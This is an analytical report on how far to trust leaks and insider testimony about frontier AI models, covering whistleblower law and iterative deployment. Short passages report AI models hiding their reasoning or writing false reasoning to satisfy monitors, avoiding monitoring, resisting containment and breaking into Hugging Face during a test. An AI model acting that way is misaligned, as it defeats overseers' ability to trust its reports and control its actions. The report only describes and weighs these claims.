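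A committee of OpenAI's new board commissioned that review, so it wasn't fully independent. But WilmerHale could question the people who made the decision, so its review is better evidence of their reasons than two unnamed sources. The summary doesn't mention the letter, so researchers may still have written one. At least one director probably didn't need it to learn about the research, since OpenAI's credits for o1 list Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board that fired Altman, as a foundational contributor to the reasoning work.

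Reuters was fairly careful, describing the letter as one of several grievances. Other outlets repeated the story without adding sources, so their coverage still rested on the word of the same two people, and they sometimes introduced mistakes. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) at one point described the letter as "sent by the board", which reverses who was warning whom.

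### The Mythos draft

Anthropic exposed Mythos by mistake when a faulty setting in its website management software left internal files open to outsiders. The files included images, PDFs and details of a private event for chief executives. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes Beatrice Nolan, the journalist who reported the lapse, and describes a draft blog post about the model.

According to the draft, Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger and more expensive than Opus. It scored dramatically higher on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and was "far ahead of any other AI model" in cyber capabilities.

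Most of this proved accurate. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model, then announced it on 7 April. By then, according to the newsletter AI For All, the company reported that Mythos had found thousands of unknown bugs in major operating systems and browsers. The new tier was also real, since Anthropic later sold its Fable models alongside Opus. The claim about cost has some indirect support. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Officials worried about hacking, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both those customers and the government.

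A genuine company document can still contain exaggerations. This one was a draft announcement, written to impress readers, and a phrase like "dramatically higher" could describe either two or eight months of ordinary progress. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it was too early to change any forecasts based on the leak. That was sensible given what people outside Anthropic knew, even though the jump turned out to be unusually large.

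Measuring the jump took much longer than confirming that the model existed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that METR's 80% time horizon rose from 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 to just over three hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. At 50% reliability, METR could only put the figure at 16 hours or more, with a range from 8.5 to 55, because just five of its 228 test tasks were long enough to help. A reporter with a draft blog post had little chance of being more precise than professional testers with access to the model.

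### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described these models as far more powerful than anything on sale and "difficult, if not impossible" to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

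Some sources thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Both companies replied, but neither reply addressed the claims about what the models could do. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson, who had said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, added that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

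The article contained no measurements that would let a reader check those claims. It cited results such as Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but those are little evidence of whether a model is controllable. It would have been useful to report how many times a model escaped from a test environment, in how many attempts, and with which safeguards switched on. A worried employee could call a model hard to contain whether it escaped once in 10,000 attempts or once in three.

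Other evidence supports part of the article. Two days before it appeared, OpenAI had published a loss for a stronger unreleased model. Ten days after it appeared, Kaplan's figures put Anthropic's best internal model almost seven points above its best public one. That is close to the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so "far more powerful" was a fair description of Anthropic's internal model. OpenAI's loss figure can't show whether the description also fit OpenAI's model.

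By then, the press had already reported that such models existed. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had covered a company report describing an internal model apparently stronger than Mythos 5. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, explaining that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to sell. A model can therefore stay internal without anyone having judged it too dangerous.

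Public evidence also suggests that powerful models are becoming harder to monitor. The Hugging Face break-in is one sign, although OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. When OpenAI released Astra, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at avoiding monitoring. This evidence does not show that the strongest models are impossible to control.

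Even if staff were right that the models were unsafe in November, the models might not stay unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused Astra because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI released the model less than a month later, on 3 September. An employee who told a reporter in mid-August that Astra was unsafe to release could have been right, but readers who concluded that it would never be released would have been wrong within a month.

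### Scoring the claims

Each leak contained several claims, and they deserve separate scores.

| Claim | Evidence at the time | What came out later | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Two people | Right | About a week |
| Q* could lead to much better reasoning | One person's account of researchers' hopes | Right, as o1 showed | Nearly ten months |
| A letter about Q* contributed to Altman's firing | Two people; Reuters had not seen the letter | Doubtful, given WilmerHale's findings | Over three months |
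| Anthropic had a new model, Mythos | Anthropic's own draft | Right | Almost none |
| Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking | Anthropic's own draft | Right | About two weeks |
| Anthropic and OpenAI had far stronger models than they sold | More than two dozen people | Right about Anthropic; unclear how far ahead OpenAI's was | Ten days for Anthropic |
| Those models might be impossible to control | The same people | Unsettled | Still open in December 2026 |

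The number of sources behind a claim is a poor guide to whether it held up. One document was enough to support the claim about Mythos, but two dozen people couldn't settle whether anyone could control the newest models. That was harder to prove because it concerned the limits of what safety researchers might achieve.

### Judging a new report

Readers can first check whether the reporter saw a document or only heard someone describe it. For its 2024 story on Strawberry, Reuters saw an internal plan for models that would browse the web on their own to do "deep research", with help from a "computer-using agent". In early 2025, OpenAI launched a product called deep research and a model called Computer-Using Agent. The plan was excellent evidence of what OpenAI was trying to build but much weaker evidence of its progress, since Reuters could not establish the plan's exact date or how close Strawberry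 was to release.

A leak's weight also depends on **whether its sources are independent**. If twenty employees heard about the same alarming test at the same meeting, their accounts are one piece of evidence about the model, though each is separate evidence about staff mood. Mills had sources at two competing companies, which makes a single shared rumour less likely. But a reader can't tell how many of them saw the evidence themselves and how many heard about it from colleagues.

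**Closeness to the work** matters because companies keep secrets from their own staff. A source told Reuters that how Strawberry worked was closely guarded even inside OpenAI, so an ordinary employee might have known little more than the public. Two other people had watched what OpenAI staff told them were Q* demonstrations, in which the system answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could. They could report what they saw, but they couldn't know how often the system failed, because OpenAI was running the demonstration. Reporters can seldom describe an anonymous source's job without risking revealing who the source is, but they don't have this problem with former employees who speak on the record under their own names.

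A leak is much more valuable if it includes a checkable prediction, such as a name, a date or a feature. The Mythos draft described a forthcoming model, so readers could check it by waiting for the release. A claim that a model is too dangerous ever to release is almost impossible to check, because a company that never releases the model may have held it back over cost or a change of plan. If the company releases a version with new safeguards, the original sources can reasonably say they meant a different model.

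Details that make a story less exciting deserve some extra trust. A source trying to make Q* sound frightening had no need to mention primary-school maths, and a marketing team would prefer not to emphasize how expensive Mythos was to run. Mills likewise reported that internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

### Who gains from a frightening secret

A company can profit from rumours that its unreleased model is powerful or dangerous. In mid-2024, four people told Reuters that OpenAI had been privately telling outsiders that it would soon release technology with much better reasoning. When o1 appeared in September, the company was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $150 billion, which an analyst quoted by GZERO Media thought was the best explanation for the release's timing. The essay *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the same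 suspicion about the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, since customers may pay more for a product that the government considers too dangerous for most people.

A company's commercial motive is a reason to doubt a leak's praise for an unreleased model more than the model's existence. OpenAI, for example, had a commercial reason to promote its reasoning research, and the research was real.

Employees have motives too. Someone who wants AI development to slow down may hope that a frightening story will persuade legislators or put pressure on management. Employees who think the safeguards are adequate are also less likely to call a reporter, so two dozen worried sources can't show what most staff believe. On the other hand, anonymous sources risk their jobs by talking, and those who own shares in the company may lose money if the story delays a product.

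In November 2026, Anthropic had recently gone public and OpenAI had just proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, so both might have welcomed attention to how powerful their models were. But neither company would have wanted an article in which its employees called executives out of touch with the risks. The report is therefore unlikely to be a planted marketing story, and it is good evidence of a real dispute inside the companies.

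Leaks are especially useful for learning about such disputes, because a company has little reason to publish them. They can also show roughly when a model is coming if the source is a launch document or a sales pitch. They are a much worse guide to ordinary performance, because people tell reporters about the most impressive or alarming thing a model did. The Q* result, for instance, required "vast computing resources", so it did not show what employees could get from the model every day.

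### What leaks cost

The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. A code name is of little use to a thief, but thieves could learn which company to target from the news that Anthropic had a model far ahead of others in hacking. That news came out before Anthropic announced its programme for giving the model to people who maintain important software. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in the same week. When a company fails to protect a blog post, outsiders have reason to worry about how well it protects model weights.

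Two other breaches exposed more than any of the three press leaks. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Breaches like these could greatly benefit a rival or a criminal, with very little benefit to the public. A leak about a safety dispute, by contrast, can inform voters without helping anyone steal or copy a model.

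Leaks can also damage trust inside a company. Managers who fear another leak may tell fewer employees about new models. That would make theft harder, but it would also leave fewer people who could object to how the company uses a model. Later leaks would be more likely to come from people who know less about the model.

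## Protecting and using the testimony of company employees

Employees know more about internal models than any outsider, because they use them every day. But American law protects only a narrow part of what they could report, mostly danger and lawbreaking rather than how capable a model is. The best-known former employees have mainly told the public how worried they are and how fast they expect AI to improve. Their forecasts have held up fairly well, though probably not because of secret knowledge.

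### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused when he left that year. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares at stake at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

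OpenAI gave up non-disparagement agreements like this one, which stop people from criticising a company even if they use only public facts. It did not give up confidentiality agreements, which stop people from revealing secrets even when they are praising the company. The confidentiality agreements matter more to anyone trying to learn how strong an internal model is.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that their confidentiality agreements were so broad that staff could not speak openly about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks "are not yet regulated" (the letter, quoted by LawAI). The signatories wanted companies to set up an anonymous way to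 reach directors, regulators and independent experts. If that failed, they wanted to be free to go public while still protecting trade secrets.

### Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Adler

Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2027. He then co-wrote *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025 but was still more accurate than most forecasts. Working at OpenAI may have contributed little to that accuracy, because in August 2021, before he joined the company, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that anticipated limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

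He could speak more freely about the company than about its models. In August 2024 he said that nearly half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). His best-known warnings did not describe what any particular unreleased model could do.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He said the essays drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

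His AGI date can't be checked yet, but some of his other forecasts can. He extended past growth to estimate that one big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached that rate in July, so he was slightly too optimistic about a single AI company. He also thought automated research might fit a decade of progress in AI methods into a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was closer to two years of overall progress in one.

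Steven Adler, who had led safety work on OpenAI's product launches, left the company in late 2024 after four years. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He gave no date or measurement, so the statement can't be scored as a forecast. He also argued that a careful company has to speed up when careless ones cut corners. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees made a similar argument about competition.

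### Whom SB 53 protects

Any employee in California can report a suspected violation of the law, including of SB 53, under an older whistleblower law that covers all industries. SB 53 added protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but only for "covered employees", whom it defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

It isn't clear which employees SB 53 protects. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only part of a company's safety team. Neither SB 53 nor the older law covers contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts of SB 53 included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press.

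To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law sets a high threshold of casualties and damage for such a risk, and LawAI points out that someone who expects 49 deaths would not qualify. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, protects warnings about serious harm to even one person.

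The employee can report the danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. SB 53 does not expressly protect employees who go public, even in an emergency. It also doesn't name Cal OES, which receives the companies' own risk summaries, as a recipient for these reports, though employees can report lawbreaking to it under the older law.

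From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and governor a yearly anonymised account of the employee reports the office has reviewed. This could be legislators' first official indication of how often staff raise concerns.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must update whoever made a report each month on the progress of its investigation. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

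The channel has a serious weakness, because the Act doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who sent a report. If only a few dozen people can use the channel, identifying the sender may be easy. An employee also needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

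An employee who sues has to show that their report probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them even without the report. This helps employees because a company's motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies.

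The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is negligible for OpenAI. A lawsuit is a bigger deterrent, since the employee can win damages and legal fees, and a court can intervene before the case ends.

### The federal bill and the EU directive

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, who report violations of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of casualties. They could report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

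In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to a clause about whether the company "failed to appropriately respond" to the danger. An employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee was not protected. The bill also leaves out violations of state AI laws, so it wouldn't protect someone who reported a breach of SB 53. Evaluators who test a model through an unpaid partnership would have no protection against the developer.

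The federal bill's treatment of confidentiality agreements is weaker than California's in one respect. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against a whistleblower, but wouldn't punish the company for imposing one. Staff who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. California's SB 53 forbids a developer to enter into a contract that would block a covered employee's protected report.

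These critics want broad protection, and one of them runs an organisation that advises AI whistleblowers. OnLabor's *The fight to protect AI whistleblowers* also finds SB 53 too weak, but notes that lawmakers must weigh disclosure against legitimate trade secrets. Concern for trade secrets is a better argument against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting confidential reports to officials.

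The federal bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote. The original bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

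The EU adopted a whistleblower directive in 2019. It covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members, which matters where both partners work in AI. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to breaches of that Act, effective August 2026. Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

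But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, not reports of dangers that are legal. Since the AI Act may not cover models used only internally, an employee in Paris might not know whether there was a breach to report. The directive still protects employees who had reasonable grounds to believe that the matter fell within its scope, even if they were wrong.

### An engineer who sees no law broken

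Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the software that a large AI company uses to train its models. For two months she has been using an unreleased model that can finish a month of AI research in an afternoon. She thinks Congress doesn't know such a model exists. The company has followed its safety framework and sent California its summaries, and she knows of no false statement it has made.

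She probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53, because her job is to keep training runs going, not to manage the risk of accidents. Even if she were, a model that speeds up research doesn't by itself pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The federal bill would cover her and relax the risk requirement, but she would still need to identify a specific danger.

| Whom she could tell | Protection under SB 53 | Protection if the federal bill became law |
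|---|---|---|
| Her manager | No, on these facts | Only if she can point to a specific danger |
| The anonymous internal channel | No, and the company may not let her use it | The same, if the report reaches someone with power to act |
| California's Attorney General | No, on these facts | No clear protection, because the bill doesn't list state officials |
| A federal agency | No, on these facts | Only for a specific danger, and perhaps only if the agency regulates or enforces the law |
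| A member of Congress | No, and "federal authority" may not include Congress | Only if she can point to a specific danger |
| A journalist or the public | No | No |

She can still raise the matter with her manager, but she has no clear whistleblower protection if the company punishes her for it. Telling Congress or a journalist about the model would probably also break her confidentiality agreement. The federal bill may not even protect a report to CAISI, the government's main AI testing centre, because CAISI is part of NIST, which is not a regulator.

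But suppose the company's published framework promises a risk assessment before staff use any new model widely, and she has good reason to believe the company skipped the assessment for this model. She would then be protected if she reported the suspected violation to the Attorney General or Cal OES, whatever her job. So an employee in her position should start by comparing the company's framework with what the company does.

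If she instead worked on hacking tests and knew that the model could break into power grids and often evaded its monitors, she would have a good case for protection as a covered employee. An official would then learn about the model's most dangerous ability, but might still hear nothing about its effect on research.

If METR interviewed an employee with her company's permission, she could describe the company's internal model without breaking her confidentiality agreement, though the company might redact what she said. She could also say publicly that she was worried, without explaining why.

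### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. A copy of the signatory list made that day had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

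The letter's signatories wrote that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. The letter showed outsiders that many people with inside knowledge took rapid acceleration seriously, but it contained no secrets and didn't show how good any internal model was.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that people who signed the same text did not all agree with each other. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, commented that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, thought the leading companies were very close to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic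 also signed, but said the current pace was not yet dangerous.

The number of signatures on the open letter is hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, and many employees may not have seen the letter yet. Anthropic's chief executive had signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so employees at those companies could sign without defying their leadership. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, perhaps because some feared consequences at work.

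The signatories were also reacting to public news. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the letter to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had admitted causing a week earlier. Some people may have signed because of that incident rather than anything they had seen at work.

Even so, the letter was a useful early signal. It came about three months before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, became more hopeful about how society would handle AI, largely because of the letter. He learned something about current employees' views that he evidently couldn't have assumed from his own time at the company.

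Willison's list of the letter's signatories also includes Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, a company that outsiders otherwise know almost nothing about. His signature shows that he shared the concern about pace, but not what the company has built. Mowshowitz noticed that staff from SpaceX, which owns xAI, were conspicuously missing.

### How far to trust an insider

Employees are most reliable about things they saw or did themselves. An engineer can describe the tasks a model completed last week, but may be no better than a good outside forecaster at predicting when AGI will arrive. Even people who test models for a living can underestimate future progress, as Rahtz's surprise shows.

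Owning shares can bias an employee toward overstating or understating the company's progress. Shares may become more valuable if people think the company has an extraordinary secret model, and less valuable if that belief leads to strict regulation. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to speak freely, which is strong evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Former employees can also have new financial interests. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund based on his view of AI, so he can profit if investors come to share it.

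An employee's grievance against a company is a reason to check their claims rather than dismiss them. Someone who was fired may exaggerate the company's faults, but may also have been fired for noticing them.

Who leaves also affects what the public hears. If people worried about safety are more likely to quit and speak out, former employees will sound more alarmed than the average current employee. Those who stay may be more optimistic, or may be just as worried but have more to lose. Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Adler all worked on safety or governance at OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same warning from people in different jobs at different companies. The 2026 letter is better in this respect because its signatories included engineers, recruiters and salespeople at several competing companies.

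**Former employees' knowledge of models soon goes out of date.** If internal models are two to four months ahead of public ones, what a departing employee knows about the best model may be public within a few months. Adler announced his departure five weeks after OpenAI had shown o3, so the strongest model he had seen may already have been public. Former employees' knowledge of how a company treats warnings, or who can overrule its safety team, stays useful for longer. To learn what the newest models can do, legislators need to hear from current employees, who have the most to lose by answering.

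## Releasing models in steps so that society can adapt

Iterative deployment means releasing successive models in small steps so that people and institutions can learn and adjust. OpenAI has been its best-known defender. Experience since 2019 partly supports the approach, because schools and employers changed their rules within months of getting ChatGPT. But governments have reacted at least as much to publicity and accidents, which can happen without a public release, as to model releases, and most of their laws have taken years.

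### OpenAI's four claims

OpenAI's argument combines four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. The first is that public use reveals harms that tests miss. OpenAI concedes in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it can't predict every way people will use or abuse a model, however long it tests. Because OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, it can watch for misuse and build defences against what it finds. Dwarkesh Patel similarly argued, when interviewing Ilya Sutskever, that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

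This is the best-supported of the four. In 2023, for example, Samsung found that its engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. No test of the model would have caught the problem, because the model was working as intended.

OpenAI also claims that experience informs people better than reports do. Sutskever told Patel that reading an essay about AI and seeing an AI do something are "incomparable". His support is notable because his company, Safe Superintelligence, was founded to release nothing before superintelligence. He said he now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally, and that this might change the company's plans.

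In a 2023 essay on preparing for AGI, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives people time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulations. It also lets people make mistakes while the stakes are fairly low, so that humanity has more than one chance to get AI right. If companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, withholding the early versions delays the shock to society and makes it larger.

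OpenAI presented this approach as conditional, saying in the same essay that it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), Sam Altman called iterative deployment the industry standard.

### Why the steps have to be small

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, says that if progress is continuous, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one. This is the main assumption behind releasing models in steps, and it holds only if the two systems are similar enough for the lessons to carry over.

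Zvi Mowshowitz supported releasing models in steps at the time, but disputed this assumption in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He thinks there have already been several jumps, plausibly including GPT-4 and o1, and that existing precautions may suddenly stop working at a future one. Claude Mythos Preview is a good example. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have learned only a limited amount about a model with that ability from months of watching customers use Opus 4.6.

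The argument also depends on a small gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's internal models gained about 3.5 points a month on the company's capability index in autumn 2026. If a company's internal models improved steadily at that pace and it released its best one every six weeks, each release would score about five points higher than the last. If it released one every six months, each step would be 21 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart.

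Even frequent releases can't protect anyone from what a model does before its release. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was internal-only, and customers' experience with weaker models did not prevent the attack.

### The argument over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate online abuse. OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November.

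*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI used the delay to monitor online forums for plans to misuse the model, while four research institutions studied its risks. OpenAI also hoped the delay would give the public time to become a little less trusting of written text.

Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. Another of OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it was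 becoming less useful.

In a March 2025 post, OpenAI described the episode differently. It said that people who expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that OpenAI had done this with GPT-2. By this account, OpenAI later replaced that thinking with iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan that release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. He said that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each one, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the post implied that a company should keep releasing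 models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. They give misuse as the reason for caution and describe using each release to inform the next, although he co-wrote one of them and was defending his own work. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, after first withholding the full model, so the plan may have been partly improvised.

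OpenAI has since moved closer to Brundage's account. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but said it had led the company to discover iterative deployment. The lack of misuse doesn't show that waiting was a mistake, because nobody could have known the outcome in advance. As Mowshowitz points out, releasing a model in steps lets a developer test whether a fear is justified while it can still stop.

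### Did access or publicity cause the response?

Public access is only one way in which people learn about a model. The table compares some responses to GPT-2, ChatGPT and Mythos Preview.

| Response | Date | Who could use the model | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers held back their largest text generators | By May 2019 | The public, but only smaller versions of GPT-2 | Publicity |
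| New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT, then dropped the ban | January and May 2023 | The public | Access |
| Samsung banned staff from using AI chatbots on work devices | May 2023 | The public | Access |
| Anthropic and its partners found over 10,000 serious software flaws | By May 2026 | About 50 partners | Limited access |
| President Trump ordered a voluntary testing scheme for models with strong hacking skills | June 2026 | Partners only | Probably publicity and official briefings |

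Schools and employers needed rules because students and staff were already using ChatGPT. Developers had access to closely related models for months before its launch, but the public reacted far less to those. A free and simple chat page apparently mattered more than a gain in ability, although the heavy publicity around ChatGPT makes the two effects hard to separate.

Governments have been able to act without the public having access to a model. The June order came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when hardly anyone outside the partner organisations had tried it. OpenAI's proposal to extend California's law to models still in training followed the Hugging Face break-in rather than a product launch. Accurate public disclosure might therefore give legislators much of what they need, if they believe it.

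People may not believe what a company says about a model it hasn't released. In June 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He was probably wrong about Mythos's ability. Besides Mozilla's results, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But his complaint was fair, and a public release would have let sceptics test the model themselves.

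Releasing a model gives people a chance to learn what it can do, but many never try anything difficult with it. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do as "immense". Surveys in 2026 found widespread concern about AI and mostly occasional use.

### Keeping up with new models

New York City's schools reacted to ChatGPT about five weeks after its launch. California took 34 months to sign SB 53 into law, and the EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 44 months after the launch. Those laws don't depend on the details of one model, so they can still be useful when a new one arrives. But a legislature can take much longer than a school to adapt to a release.

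Research on the effects of AI is often too slow as well. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that developers have no standard interval between release stages, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. If a company releases a model every six weeks and a study of one model's effects takes three months, two newer models will be on sale by the time the results appear. A study of how students cheat may still be useful then, since their habits change slowly, but a study of which cyberattacks the model can carry out will be much less useful.

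Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He is right that the changes should be small, but frequent releases leave less time to study each model. A company can keep the changes small and still leave time between releases only if it slows its overall progress.

OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits would do something like this. The latest version, *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, would require safeguards before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Two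 weeks allows more internal testing, but it doesn't give the public time to adapt to a model it hasn't seen.

### Consent and irreversible harm

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry could get away with it. Some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, such as a teacher with a pile of machine-written essays or someone a fraudster impersonates. OpenAI can reply that its customers choose to use its products, but that doesn't answer the objection for these people.

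But keeping models internal doesn't solve the consent problem. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test. After a public release, people at least know the experiment is happening, so they can complain, sue or vote for restrictions.

Altman (2025) acknowledged in *The Gentle Singularity* that even a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people rely on a system. If 300 million people each used a model once a day and one use in a million caused serious harm, the model would harm 300 people a day. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of catching the fault. Wide use exposes more people to such a fault, but it may also be the only way to discover it. This is a good reason to expand access gradually, starting with thousands of users instead of millions.

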